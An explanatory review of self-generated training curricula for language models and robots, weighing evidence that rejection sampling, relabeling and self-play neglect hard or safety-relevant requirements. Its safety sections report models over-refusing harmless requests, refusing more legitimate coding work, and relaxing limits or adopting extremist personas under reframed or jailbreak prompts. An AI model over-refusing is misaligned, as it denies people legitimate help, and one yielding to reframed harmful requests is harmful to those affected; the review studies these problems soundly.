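# Do Self-Generated Curricula Neglect the Hardest and Most Safety-Relevant Requirements?

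## What training on a model's own successes means, and how a requirement can be lost

A self-generated curriculum is training material that depends, wholly or partly, on the answers the model being trained gets right, the outcomes it happens to reach, or the tasks it writes for itself. Researchers have trained robotic arms this way since at least 2017. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now use the same idea to make their models better at mathematics, programming and following instructions.

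A model trained on its own successes may learn little about requirements it rarely meets. People often also suspect that safety and honesty are among those requirements. The two suspicions need separate evidence, because safety can suffer for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

A requirement is a condition that an output must meet to be acceptable. For example, the final answer must be correct, a letter must stay under 200 words, a reply must give no help with a crime, or the model must admit when it does not know. A single prompt, the question or instruction given to the model, can carry several requirements. The pass rate, written p, is the probability that a single attempt by the current model on a given prompt succeeds. Trainers estimate it by having the model try several times and calculating the share of attempts that succeed. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses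 the share of wrong answers, called the fail rate.

A requirement is hard if the current model rarely meets it, so difficulty depends on the model and can change as it trains. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with a language model for which two-digit addition was hard, since it got fewer than one in a hundred sums right.

### The shared loop

Rejection sampling, hindsight relabeling and self-play all use the same loop. The model makes an attempt, such as writing an answer or moving a robot arm. A check or rule then keeps the attempt, discards it, or changes the description of its goal. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the retained behaviour more probable, and the updated model produces the next round of attempts.

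In the simplest version, rejection sampling, researchers draw several answers per prompt, discard those that fail a check, and train on the rest. Zelikman and colleagues start with a large set of problems with known final answers and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each problem, and if the answer matches the known one, the reasoning goes into a training set. The researchers fine-tune the model on that set (fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of material) and repeat the process until performance stops rising. They use one attempt per problem, while later versions use many. Because only the final answer is checked, bad reasoning that arrives at the right answer gets through. Where no exact check exists, a second model that has learned human preferences can pick the best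 answer instead, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains.

Hindsight relabeling makes use of failures. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, even though the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method stores the attempt twice, once as a failure at its original goal and once as a success at the goal it reached. This requires a rule that turns any outcome into a goal which that outcome satisfies. Such a rule is trivial for the position of a puck but much harder for an essay. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes the method as still the most common form of goal relabeling.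 *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to robots that take instructions in words. When the robot fails a task beyond its ability, the method relabels the attempt with a task that it accomplished.

In self-play, copies of one model, or one model in different roles, compete or set each other tasks, which can also remove the need for tasks from outside. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single language model writes short programming tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. A Python interpreter runs the code to find the right answer, then checks the solver's answer against it. The solver learns from the results of these checks. The proposer learns from a learnability reward, which it earns for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always.

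### Why developers train this way

Human-written answers are expensive. Zelikman and colleagues judged it infeasible to have people write out reasoning for every interesting problem, and Zhao and colleagues add that the most advanced models have no stronger model to copy from. A training loop that needs only final answers, or only an interpreter, avoids most of this expense. Rewards from this kind of automatic check are called verifiable rewards, and *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) describes them as a main support of current training for reasoning and agents.

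The other reason is that an update needs successes to work with, and the model's own successes show where it has something to learn from. Write J for the expected number of problems that the model gets right. The direction in which training should move the parameters to raise J is, in Zelikman and colleagues' derivation,

$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p_M(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\right]$$

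Here $x_i$ is a problem, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ the reasoning and answer that the model M produces. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)$ equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A failed attempt therefore contributes nothing, so a problem that the model always fails contributes nothing however often it comes up.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares attempts instead of filtering them. It is a prominent method of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward rather than by example. GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt and scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. If every answer fails, every answer sits at the average and the prompt produces no update. The same happens if every answer succeeds. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a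 group contains both outcomes:

$$s(p;G)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is above 99% at p = 0.5, about 8% at p = 0.01 and under 1% at p = 0.001. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run at the bottom of that range, on a task far too hard for the model, where the reward was exactly zero for 156 steps and had no prospect of rising.

Practitioners therefore routinely discard tasks with pass rates at zero or at the maximum, as *Ignorance or Incompetence?* notes. *sGPO* (2026) estimates each prompt's pass rate from eight attempts and drops prompts above 0.75. It also leaves prompts with no successes out of the main training set, though it mixes a fraction of them back in. Eight failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve a prompt. A prompt with a true pass rate of 5% has roughly a two-in-three chance of showing no success in eight attempts, so a filter like this will remove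 some prompts from which the model could have learned. Between the extremes, each method has its own prompt weight, a factor that scales a prompt's contribution according to its pass rate.

### Four ways to lose a requirement

Successes on hard questions may be too rare for sampling to catch. Rejection sampling usually gives every question the same number of attempts, according to Tong and colleagues, so the training set can end up with few or no examples from hard questions even though nobody chose to exclude them. Ten attempts at a question yield nine training examples on average if the model succeeds 90% of the time, but only half an example if it succeeds 5% of the time. More attempts help if successes are merely rare. They help less on the problems that *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes, where a model fails often and gives nearly the same wrong answer each time. Zelikman and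 colleagues get around the shortage by showing the model the correct answer and asking for reasoning that leads to it, which requires someone to know the answer.

Relabeling a failure as a success can remove the failed requirement from the goal. Suppose a household asks for a vegetarian dinner for six at under £30, and the cook makes a beef stew for six that cost £25. If the request is changed afterwards to "dinner for six at under £30", the stew counts as a complete success. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to instructions for language models. It treats an instruction as a task plus a list of constraints, finds the constraints that a failed response satisfied, deletes the others from the instruction, and rewards the response as a success on what remains. (The paper's "hard constraints" are those that a simple rule can check, such as length,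 not those that are difficult to meet.) The constraints that the model fails most often are the most likely to be deleted. But Zhang and colleagues also keep the original instruction in the training data, as Andrychowicz and colleagues keep the original goal, so the rewriting dilutes the requirement without erasing it. Experiments are needed to measure how much this dilution affects what the model learns.

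When developers average several scores into one reward, a language model can raise that reward fastest by improving on the easier requirements. A response that meets four out of five constraints earns 0.8 whether it misses a word limit or a ban on giving out a drug dose. Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of averaging could lead a model to neglect certain constraints. A constraint can be neglected even if the model meets it more than rarely, as long as improvement on the others comes sooner.

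The generated tasks may also never test the requirement. A proposer that writes programming puzzles for an interpreter to mark gives the solver no occasion to decline a request or admit ignorance, however well the puzzles match the solver's skill. Verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so requirements outside that notion go unscored. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out that developers also have less room to add safety examples when a system generates its own training material than they do in ordinary fine-tuning. This kind of loss does not depend on difficulty. The tasks can omit a requirement that the model meets 99 times in a hundred just as easily as one it never meets.

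### Hard requirements and safety requirements

A requirement is safety-relevant if breaking it can hurt people or seriously mislead them. A competition geometry problem can be very hard and have no bearing on safety, while refusing a plain request for help with a violent crime is safety-relevant but easy for a model that has had safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September of that year, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of single harmful requests without standing instructions, and to 99.53% with the ones Anthropic gives it on its consumer site. It refused none of the harmless requests on sensitive subjects without those instructions and 0.34% with them.

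The model did worse on long or reframed requests. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user intended, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to adopt an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

A model must also avoid over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refuses everything resists every disguise but is useless, so tests should check whether the same model both refuses disguised harmful requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found practically no correlation between how often a model over-refuses and how often it complies with harmful requests (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.70% of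 harmless requests and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

Progress on refusing harmful requests can come at the expense of answering legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate requests. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain for one generation, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether it came from better judgment or a greater readiness to refuse.

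The argument that hard requirements lose out therefore applies to a safety requirement only if the model rarely meets it. That is often plausible for disguised requests paired with innocent look-alikes. It is false for plain refusals by a model with safety training, and if those refusals disappear, the more likely causes are a competing reward or a set of tasks that never requires them. Honesty requirements also differ in difficulty. Any language model can abstain, by saying that a question has no answer or that it does not know the answer, but it is hard to do so only when the statement is true.

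### What would support or refute the claim

A curriculum with few hard problems may still produce a model that solves them, because skill from easier problems carries over. Counting training examples therefore won't settle whether a curriculum neglects the hardest requirements. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues call their method an implicit curriculum because the goals it replays shift by themselves from ones that a random agent could reach to harder ones. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* also relies on progress transferring from the tasks a robot accomplished by accident to the one it failed.

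A test of the claim about hard requirements has to measure the finished model's performance. Researchers would sort test prompts by their pass rate before training, then train one model on the self-generated curriculum and another, with the same computing budget, on a version that restores hard prompts to a larger share. If the second model does clearly better on the hardest prompts, the self-generated curriculum was neglecting them. If the two perform about equally on those prompts, the claim fails, even if the self-generated training data was skewed toward easier prompts.

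To measure safety, Shao and colleagues make the natural comparison, which is between one model before and after training. A fall in refusals then shows that safety was lost, but not why. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken safety behaviour, and a self-trained model may refuse less for the same reason. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) both treat this weakening as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while they learn new ones.

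Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran a comparison that can tell these explanations apart. They kept the questions in a fine-tuning dataset fixed and trained a model on either the dataset's answers or the model's own. Self-generation would be implicated if the model's own answers did more damage, while equal or lesser damage would point to forgetting or something else about ordinary fine-tuning. They also repeated each run with five random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that fix the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, changing only the seed moved a model's harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, so a single run per condition is weak evidence.

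That design varies only the answers, whereas self-play also varies the tasks. A fair control for self-play would use the same amount of training on tasks from an outside source with equally little safety content. If refusals fall by the same amount under both, the damage comes from leaving the requirement out, which human curators can also do, and the remedy is to put it back. Only a larger fall under the model's own tasks would be evidence against self-generation itself. Any remedy also needs testing on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that too many safety examples made models reject harmless queries.

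## Rejection sampling on mathematics problems: how the hardest questions drop out

Researchers have measured the loss of hard questions most closely in mathematics, where a program can check the answers and people have already rated many of the problems by difficulty. MATH, a dataset of competition problems, has five levels of difficulty, and the hardest, Level 5, is the largest group in its training set. In 2024 Tong and colleagues examined how well MetaMathQA, a leading training set at the time, covered those levels. Its makers had used GPT-3.5 to write new answers to the MATH questions and had kept the correct ones. They had no new answer for 51.1% of the Level 5 questions, and only 10.5% of the samples came from that level. The dataset covered 98.1% of the Level 1 questions and 82.8% of the questions overall, so the gap at Level 5 was hard to see from the overall figure.

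The hardest questions drop out because every question gets the same number of attempts. If a model attempts three questions ten times each, with pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01, it produces on average 9, 3 and 0.1 correct answers. The easiest question then supplies about three-quarters of the training examples and the hardest under 1%. About 90% of the time, the model produces no correct answers to the hardest question.

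Most of the missing answers could be found with more attempts. Tong and colleagues gave DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model specialised in mathematics, repeated attempts at 500 MATH test questions. It solved about 90% of them at least once in a little over 100 attempts, and more than 99% with enough attempts. Some of those successes may be lucky, since bad reasoning can sometimes lead to the right answer over hundreds of attempts.

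### Paying for more answers to hard questions

Tong and colleagues replaced the fixed number of attempts with a target number of correct answers. Under their Uniform rule, the model keeps trying each question until it has 40 correct answers. Under their Prop2Diff rule, the target rises in proportion to the fail rate, up to 192 for the hardest questions. For the three questions above, Uniform takes about 44, 133 and 4,000 attempts on average. The Prop2Diff targets are roughly 19, 134 and 190 correct answers, and reaching the last one takes about 19,000 attempts.

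Sampling would never finish for a few questions, so the researchers capped the attempts per question. With a cap of 2,048, over 90% of questions reached their Uniform target, for a total of around 5 million attempts. Prop2Diff needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million attempts to reach its target on the same share of questions. For the final datasets, the researchers continued until more than 95% of questions reached their targets, which took about 150 million attempts and 160 days of computing time on an A100, a data-centre chip. This brought coverage of Level 5 questions to 99.1%, compared with 62.9% for plain rejection sampling with the same model.

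They then trained four models on each of three datasets (plain, Uniform and Prop2Diff), each with about 590,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of test questions each model answered correctly. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level competition problems.

| Model trained | Dataset | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Plain | 82.3 | 38.7 | 8.7 |
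| | Uniform | 82.6 | 43.5 | 13.2 |
| | Prop2Diff | 81.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Plain | 81.7 | 39.7 | 9.3 |
| | Uniform | 82.5 | 45.3 | 13.6 |
| | Prop2Diff | 81.1 | 46.6 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Plain | 88.2 | 53.0 | 19.1 |
| | Uniform | 88.2 | 52.9 | 21.3 |
| | Prop2Diff | 86.8 | 53.6 | 21.7 |
| Llama3-70B | Plain | 90.3 | 53.1 | 19.3 |
| | Uniform | 90.4 | 54.9 | 19.1 |
| | Prop2Diff | 89.6 | 56.1 | 20.0 |

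The two small general-purpose models gained five to seven points on MATH and about as much on the olympiad problems. The other two gained much less, and Tong and colleagues suggest they may have already learned most of what they could from these questions. Prop2Diff also slightly lowered every model's score on GSM8K.

This is decent evidence that plain rejection sampling neglects hard questions, with two reservations. First, the datasets were the same size, but the corrected ones took far more attempts to build. The comparison therefore shows that adding a correct answer to a hard question helps more than adding another answer to an easy one, but not whether it helps enough to justify hundreds of times as many attempts. Second, one model wrote the answers and others were trained on them, so the questions counted as "hard" were hard for the first model and may not have been hard for the others.

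In small datasets, Prop2Diff could also leave an easy question with no new answers. Guaranteeing each easy question at least one raised GSM8K scores by about eight points. Giving hard questions the same guarantee under plain sampling barely changed MATH scores, which suggests that one example is enough for an easy question but hard questions need many.

### Repeating the loop

In true self-training, the same model writes the answers, learns from them and writes the next batch, so an imbalance can compound. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) calls this tail narrowing, where the tail is the set of questions that the model rarely gets right. The paper illustrates it with a bell curve whose variance shrinks by a factor λ when sampling favours likely outcomes. If λ is 0.8 in every round, about half the variance is left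 after three rounds. The illustration assumes the narrowing and doesn't explain it. It also leaves out that the list of questions stays the same, so a question that yields nothing in one round gets another chance in the next, possibly with a better model.

Their experiments covered four models of seven or eight billion parameters, 10,000 training problems and four rounds. With only one or two attempts per question, three of the models performed worse than they had after ordinary training on the dataset's own written solutions. With more attempts, scores rose until the third round, with the largest gain in the first. But the first round was the training on written solutions, so that gain did not come from self-generated answers. With eight attempts per question, Mistral-7B's average score on tests resembling the training data fell from 28.27% after training on the written solutions alone to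 25.22% after self-training, while DeepSeekMath-7B's rose from 50.01% to 52.22%.

To test whether the loss of the hardest questions was responsible, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for every question the model had failed at every attempt. Scores improved regardless of the number of attempts. This fits their explanation, although adding good written solutions might have helped for questions of any difficulty.

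*DAST* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama-3.1-8B through several rounds, using difficulty levels measured on the starting model, and found the same drift toward easy questions. With ordinary rejection sampling, the training set grew from 50,000 examples in the first round to 55,000 in the second and 58,000 in the third and fourth, so the model was collecting more correct answers even as the mix became easier. Its answers to hard questions were also too short, about the same length as its answers to easy ones.

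Their correction makes three times as many attempts at questions with a pass rate between 0.4 and 0.8, and five times as many at those below 0.4. It also shows the model longer worked examples before it tries a harder question. Matching the examples to the difficulty gave an average score of 41.94% on the kinds of problem the model had trained on, compared with 35.58% when all the examples came from easy questions and 38.90% when they all came from hard ones. But when Xue and colleagues shifted a dataset of fixed size further toward hard questions, it did worse than a balanced one. They suspect that too many hard examples damage the model's skill on simple questions, which would fit the small GSM8K losses under Prop2Diff.

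Repeated rounds of training can keep improving a model. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical exam questions. Their smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 38.10%. When it learned from one attempt per question, it scored 35.98%, 37.78% and 38.49% over three rounds, ending close to where it began. With ten attempts per question, it reached 41.63%, 42.81% and 45.48%, and was still improving at the end. The hardest questions still dropped out. Even the larger Qwen2.5-7B found no correct answer in ten attempts for more than 500 of roughly 8,300 questions.

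### Cheaper ways to reach a hard answer

More attempts soon bring diminishing returns. When Ding and colleagues allowed Llama2-7B up to 64 extra attempts at each tail question, the share of training questions with at least one correct answer rose from 52.6% to 77.1%. Raising the limit to 128 increased that share only to 80.7%, and the average test score rose from 23.73% to 23.84% with 50% more attempts.

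Guided sampling gives the model help on the questions it fails. Ding and colleagues tried four kinds of help:

- the correct answer, as Zelikman and colleagues had done in *STaR*;
- a complete reference solution;
- comments on the failed attempt from a stronger model;
- the opening steps of a reference solution, with more steps added after each failure.

All four used less than a quarter as many attempts as the 128-attempt version. With complete solutions, Llama2-7B produced a correct answer to 99.9% of the questions and scored 24.32% on the test. With opening steps, it produced a correct answer to only 82.0% of the questions but scored 25.91% on the test, the best of the four.

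Coverage is a poor guide to what the model has learned, because a model given the answer or the whole solution can skip steps, or copy the right answer onto reasoning that doesn't lead there, and the check accepts both. A model given a partial solution still has to do some of the work. Someone also has to supply the reference material, so guided sampling lacks some of the independence from human solutions that made self-training attractive.

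Zhong and colleagues salvage failed attempts instead. A model sometimes reaches the right answer partway through its reasoning and then abandons it. Their method looks for that point, cuts the reasoning there and has the model give its final answer. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's first-round score on the medical exam from 41.63% to 44.46%, whereas giving the model the correct answer as a hint brought no gain. The method doesn't help with what they call "absolutely hard queries", where no failed attempt reaches the right answer at any point.

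Extra attempts also help so little because they tend to resemble each other. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, collected 1,833 programming problems that a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Four ordinary attempts per problem solved 42 of them. The researchers then had the model draw up a tree of possible approaches and follow four different branches, which solved 155. (Drawing up the tree takes one extra model call per problem, which they leave out of the count.) The pass rate of a hard problem therefore depends partly on how the model generates its attempts.

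They also tested the trained models on problems from two other benchmarks (standard test sets) that were equally hard for the original model. This is close to a direct test of whether performance on the hardest requirements improves. The original model solved 5.2% of these problems within 64 attempts. Training on ordinary samples did not change that figure, and collecting 64 samples per training problem instead of four raised it only to 6.5%. Training on the four varied approaches raised it to 15.5%. Even when the researchers kept only the *incorrect* answers from the varied approaches, the trained model reached 12.8%, which suggests that filtering for correctness discards much that is useful on hard problems. On the problems that the benchmarks themselves rate as hardest, no training method made much difference.

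### The case for borderline problems

Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HS-STAR* that the hardest problems are a poor use of training resources. They had Qwen2.5-3B attempt each problem 100 times, sorted the problems into easy (pass rate above 87.5%), boundary (in between) and hardest (below 12.5%), and trained on each group separately. Training on only the boundary problems did 0.2 points better than training on the full set, while training on only the easy or only the hardest problems did much worse.

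An experiment with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared ways of allocating a fixed number of attempts, averaging eight per problem. The model first made three attempts at every problem to estimate its difficulty roughly, then used the remaining attempts on the chosen group. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Where the remaining attempts went | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
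|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary problems | 45.6 | 46.6 | 47.5 |
| Boundary and hardest | 44.2 | 44.7 | 46.0 |
| Spread evenly over all problems | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Easy problems | 42.0 | 43.0 | 44.2 |
| Hardest problems | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

Much of the apparent contradiction with Tong and colleagues comes from what each study held constant. Tong and colleagues fixed the number of correct answers and made as many attempts as they needed to reach it, whereas Xiong and colleagues fixed the number of attempts. Xiong and colleagues also trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so the scarcer kind of answer limits how many pairs a problem yields. Eight attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 give about three pairs on average. At a pass rate of 0.01, it takes an average of twelve or thirteen problems to get one pair. A model trained on the hardest group may do badly because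 it has so few pairs to learn from, regardless of how useful each pair is.

The labels overlap as well. Xue and colleagues call a question hard if its pass rate is below 0.4, and Ding and colleagues put the limit at 0.5. All three methods give extra attempts to a question with a pass rate of 0.2, which is labelled "hard" in one paper, "tail" in another and "boundary" in the third. They still differ on questions with a pass rate below about one in eight. For these, the boundary strategy seems the better choice if attempts take a lot of compute and problems are plentiful, as they were for Xiong and colleagues, who drew 7,500 new problems in each round from a filtered version of a collection of about 900,000. It seems the worse choice if the hardest problems require something the others don't.

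A model can improve on hard tests even if its training skips the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems, with the boundary strategy, compared with 44.3% with an even spread of attempts. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) trained a small model only on sums it already got right in eight out of eight attempts. The method ranked the model's correct answers by how certain it had been of each word and trained it to prefer the more certain ones. On longer sums, its accuracy at the first attempt rose from 10.63% to 22.35%, even though every training sum was easier than those in the test. The gain on GSM8K was much smaller, from 67.83% to at most 71.17%. When the model judged the quality of its own answers instead, one training method lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 55.43%. Skill therefore carries over from easy problems to hard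 ones, but how far depends on the task and on how the answers are ranked.

Recent methods mostly favour some difficulty levels but still sample from the others. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model set itself optimization problems and uses software to check the solutions. The best of its three mixes gave hard problems a weight of 0.5, medium ones 0.3 and easy ones 0.2. Favouring easy problems hurt most on the harder benchmarks. *Think2Listen* (2026), which trains on questions about audio recordings, favours problems with a pass rate between zero and 0.75 but also draws some at random from the whole training set, so problems the model has never solved keep coming up. The reinforcement learning objective can also change how much a prompt counts without changing how often it appears.

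### From mathematics to safety

The sampling argument also applies to safety requirements that a model rarely meets, such as recognizing a disguised request. Extra attempts, hints or varied approaches could help with these too, as long as someone can check the result.

That condition matters more for safety than for mathematics. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their method is tied to mathematics, where difficulty is fairly well defined. A refusal, unlike a blank answer to a mathematics problem, is sometimes correct, so a pass rate for safety means little unless the check also covers harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

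The mathematics datasets also contained their hard questions from the start, so better sampling could bring them back. If no prompt tests a requirement, better sampling can't help, and developers have to look for suitable prompts, for instance by having one model attack another.

Even a perfect correction for difficulty could leave too few examples for many safety requirements, which the model usually meets but where the rare failures matter most. Prop2Diff would allocate about 190 examples to a requirement that the model meets 1% of the time and about two to one that it meets 99% of the time. That is sensible for mathematics, since the model has little left to learn from a question it almost always gets right. But if the requirement is to refuse help with a violent crime, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million such requests.

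One result from Zhong and colleagues may be more relevant to safety than any of the figures on hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K's word problems, using a standard method that pairs the model's correct and incorrect answers, and then tested it on the medical exam, which it had not trained on. Its score fell from 52.63% after the first round to 48.39% after the second and 41.32% after the third. With their own method, which salvages failed attempts and filters out repetitive reasoning, the score stayed between 53.47% and 53.57%. They changed both things at once, so the experiment can't show which one prevented the decline. Under the standard method, though, the model did lose a skill that its curriculum never exercised, and the difficulty of the word problems may have had nothing to do with it.

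## One hard prompt under different training objectives: how much weight it gets

Suppose a model attempts two prompts equally often, a medium one with a pass rate of 0.5 and a hard one with a pass rate of 0.01. How much each prompt changes the model depends on the training objective, and the hard prompt's relative weight differs by a factor of up to 50 between common objectives. Some researchers say GRPO favours hard prompts, and others say it plays them down. Both are right, because they measure the weight differently.

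### What each objective raises

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, studied methods in which a formula turns the checker's right-or-wrong marks into a number for each answer, called its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. They proved that for a wide family of such formulas, the average update raises some increasing function h of the pass rate, and only h differs between methods.

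REINFORCE gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer 0, so its objective is the pass rate p itself, or h(p) = p. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1−p)) for a reward of 1 or 0. In very large groups, its objective is therefore the function with slope 1/√(p(1−p)), which is h(p) = 2 arcsin √p. For smaller groups, this is only approximate.

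For rejection sampling, the function is log p only with a particular normalization. Davis and Recht divide each prompt's update by the number of right answers the model found for it, so a prompt with one right answer counts as much as a prompt with seven. The function then approaches log p as the number of attempts grows, and equals log p if the model keeps trying each prompt until it has a set number of right answers.

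Tong and colleagues criticised plain rejection sampling, in which a prompt contributes in proportion to its number of successes. This makes the objective p, as in REINFORCE. Their Uniform rule sets a fixed target number of right answers for each prompt, which changes the objective to log p. Strictly, these objectives apply to a model that learns from its own answers, whereas theirs learned from another model's.

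### Two ways to measure the same weight

Raising h(p) means moving the parameters along its gradient, h′(p)∇p, so the prompt's weight on ∇p is the slope h′(p). For the hard prompt, this weight is 1 under REINFORCE, 100 under log p and about 10 under GRPO. For the medium prompt, the weights are 1, 2 and 2, respectively. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng et al., 2026) uses this measure, by which GRPO gives hard prompts extra weight.

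*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) uses a different measure of weight and describes GRPO as de-emphasizing hard prompts. It measures the weight on the difference $g_1-g_0$, where $g_1$ is the average score gradient of right answers and $g_0$ is that of wrong answers. An answer's score gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the log of that answer's probability fastest.

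The link between the two takes a few lines. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so summing over the right answers gives $\nabla p=p\,g_1$. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel:

$$p\,g_1+(1-p)\,g_0=0$$

Solving for $g_0$ gives $g_1-g_0=g_1/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$\nabla p=p(1-p)\,(g_1-g_0)$$

*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) uses the same identity. Multiplying a weight on ∇p by p(1−p) converts it into a weight on the difference.

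| Objective | Weight on ∇p | Hard prompt relative to medium | Weight on the difference | Hard prompt relative to medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE: p | 1 | 1 | p(1−p) | 0.04 |
| Normalized rejection sampling: log p | 1/p | 50 | 1−p | 2 |
| GRPO: 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 5 | √(p(1−p)) | 0.2 |

Both measures describe the same updates. The weight on ∇p doesn't account for the size of ∇p itself, which is usually tiny for a hard prompt because the model so rarely writes the answers that need to become more likely. If $g_1-g_0$ is about equally long for both prompts, ∇p is about 25 times shorter for the hard one, and GRPO's fivefold larger weight offsets only part of that. The second measure is therefore the better guide to how far each prompt moves the model, though it is still approximate because the length of $g_1-g_0$ varies from prompt to prompt.

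Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. With a single prompt, every increasing function of p peaks at the same p. With many prompts, the best solution is still the same if the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly every time. The choice can matter only because prompts compete for the same parameters and training stops before the model reaches that solution, and experiments are needed to show whether it matters in practice.

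### When every attempt fails

A group of eight attempts at the hard prompt includes a right answer only 7.7% of the time. The other groups produce no update under rejection sampling or GRPO, so multiplying the update by 100 has no effect. Davis and Recht conclude that no refinement of the method avoids this problem, because either the model or the engineer has to produce a right answer.

The finite group also weakens the corrections. With N attempts, the log objective's real weight on ∇p is

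$$w_N(p)=\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

With eight attempts, the log weight of the hard prompt is 7.7 instead of 100. On the second measure, the hard prompt gets about 0.15 times the weight of the medium one, instead of the 2 times shown in the table. For GRPO, the ratio falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, while for REINFORCE it stays at 0.04. With 128 attempts, the log weight rises to 72. *SERA* (2026) therefore gives low-pass-rate prompts a larger share of a fixed number of attempts.

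A model can still learn which answers to avoid from a group in which every answer is wrong. Heckel and colleagues' Linear-R formula gives every wrong answer an advantage of −1, even in these all-fail groups. This makes the observed mistakes less likely without indicating what should replace them. Removing the penalty from all-fail groups in a similar formula, Plateau-R, made training less stable and lowered the final score. But on a set where the model began with 1.3% accuracy, all-fail groups dominated the updates, and the researchers had to switch the penalty off for the first 50 to 100 steps.

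Tajwar and colleagues use the same formula as Linear-R except that they drop all-fail groups, which they found simpler and better. This choice hardly changes the average update. For the hard prompt and 16 attempts, the weight on ∇p is 14.9 with the penalty and 14.0 without it. The results probably conflict because the noise around that average differs between tasks.

### Filters that drop all-fail prompts

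Since uniform groups contribute nothing, many training systems remove them. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers for more prompts than it needs, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and fills the batch with the rest, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) criticizes the computation spent generating answers that are then discarded. At a pass rate of 0.01, the system has to generate about 13 groups of eight answers, on average, to get one it can keep.

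This kind of filter mostly doesn't cause neglect. It removes groups that would have had no effect through the reward, and the mix of groups that do have an effect stays the same. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 and half have 0.5, hard prompts supply about 7% of the useful groups with or without the filter. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) points out that filtering greatly increases the average penalty on a wrong answer to a hard prompt, while barely changing the average credit for a right one. These averages change only because the filter removes groups whose advantages are all zero, and the advantages within each remaining group are unchanged.

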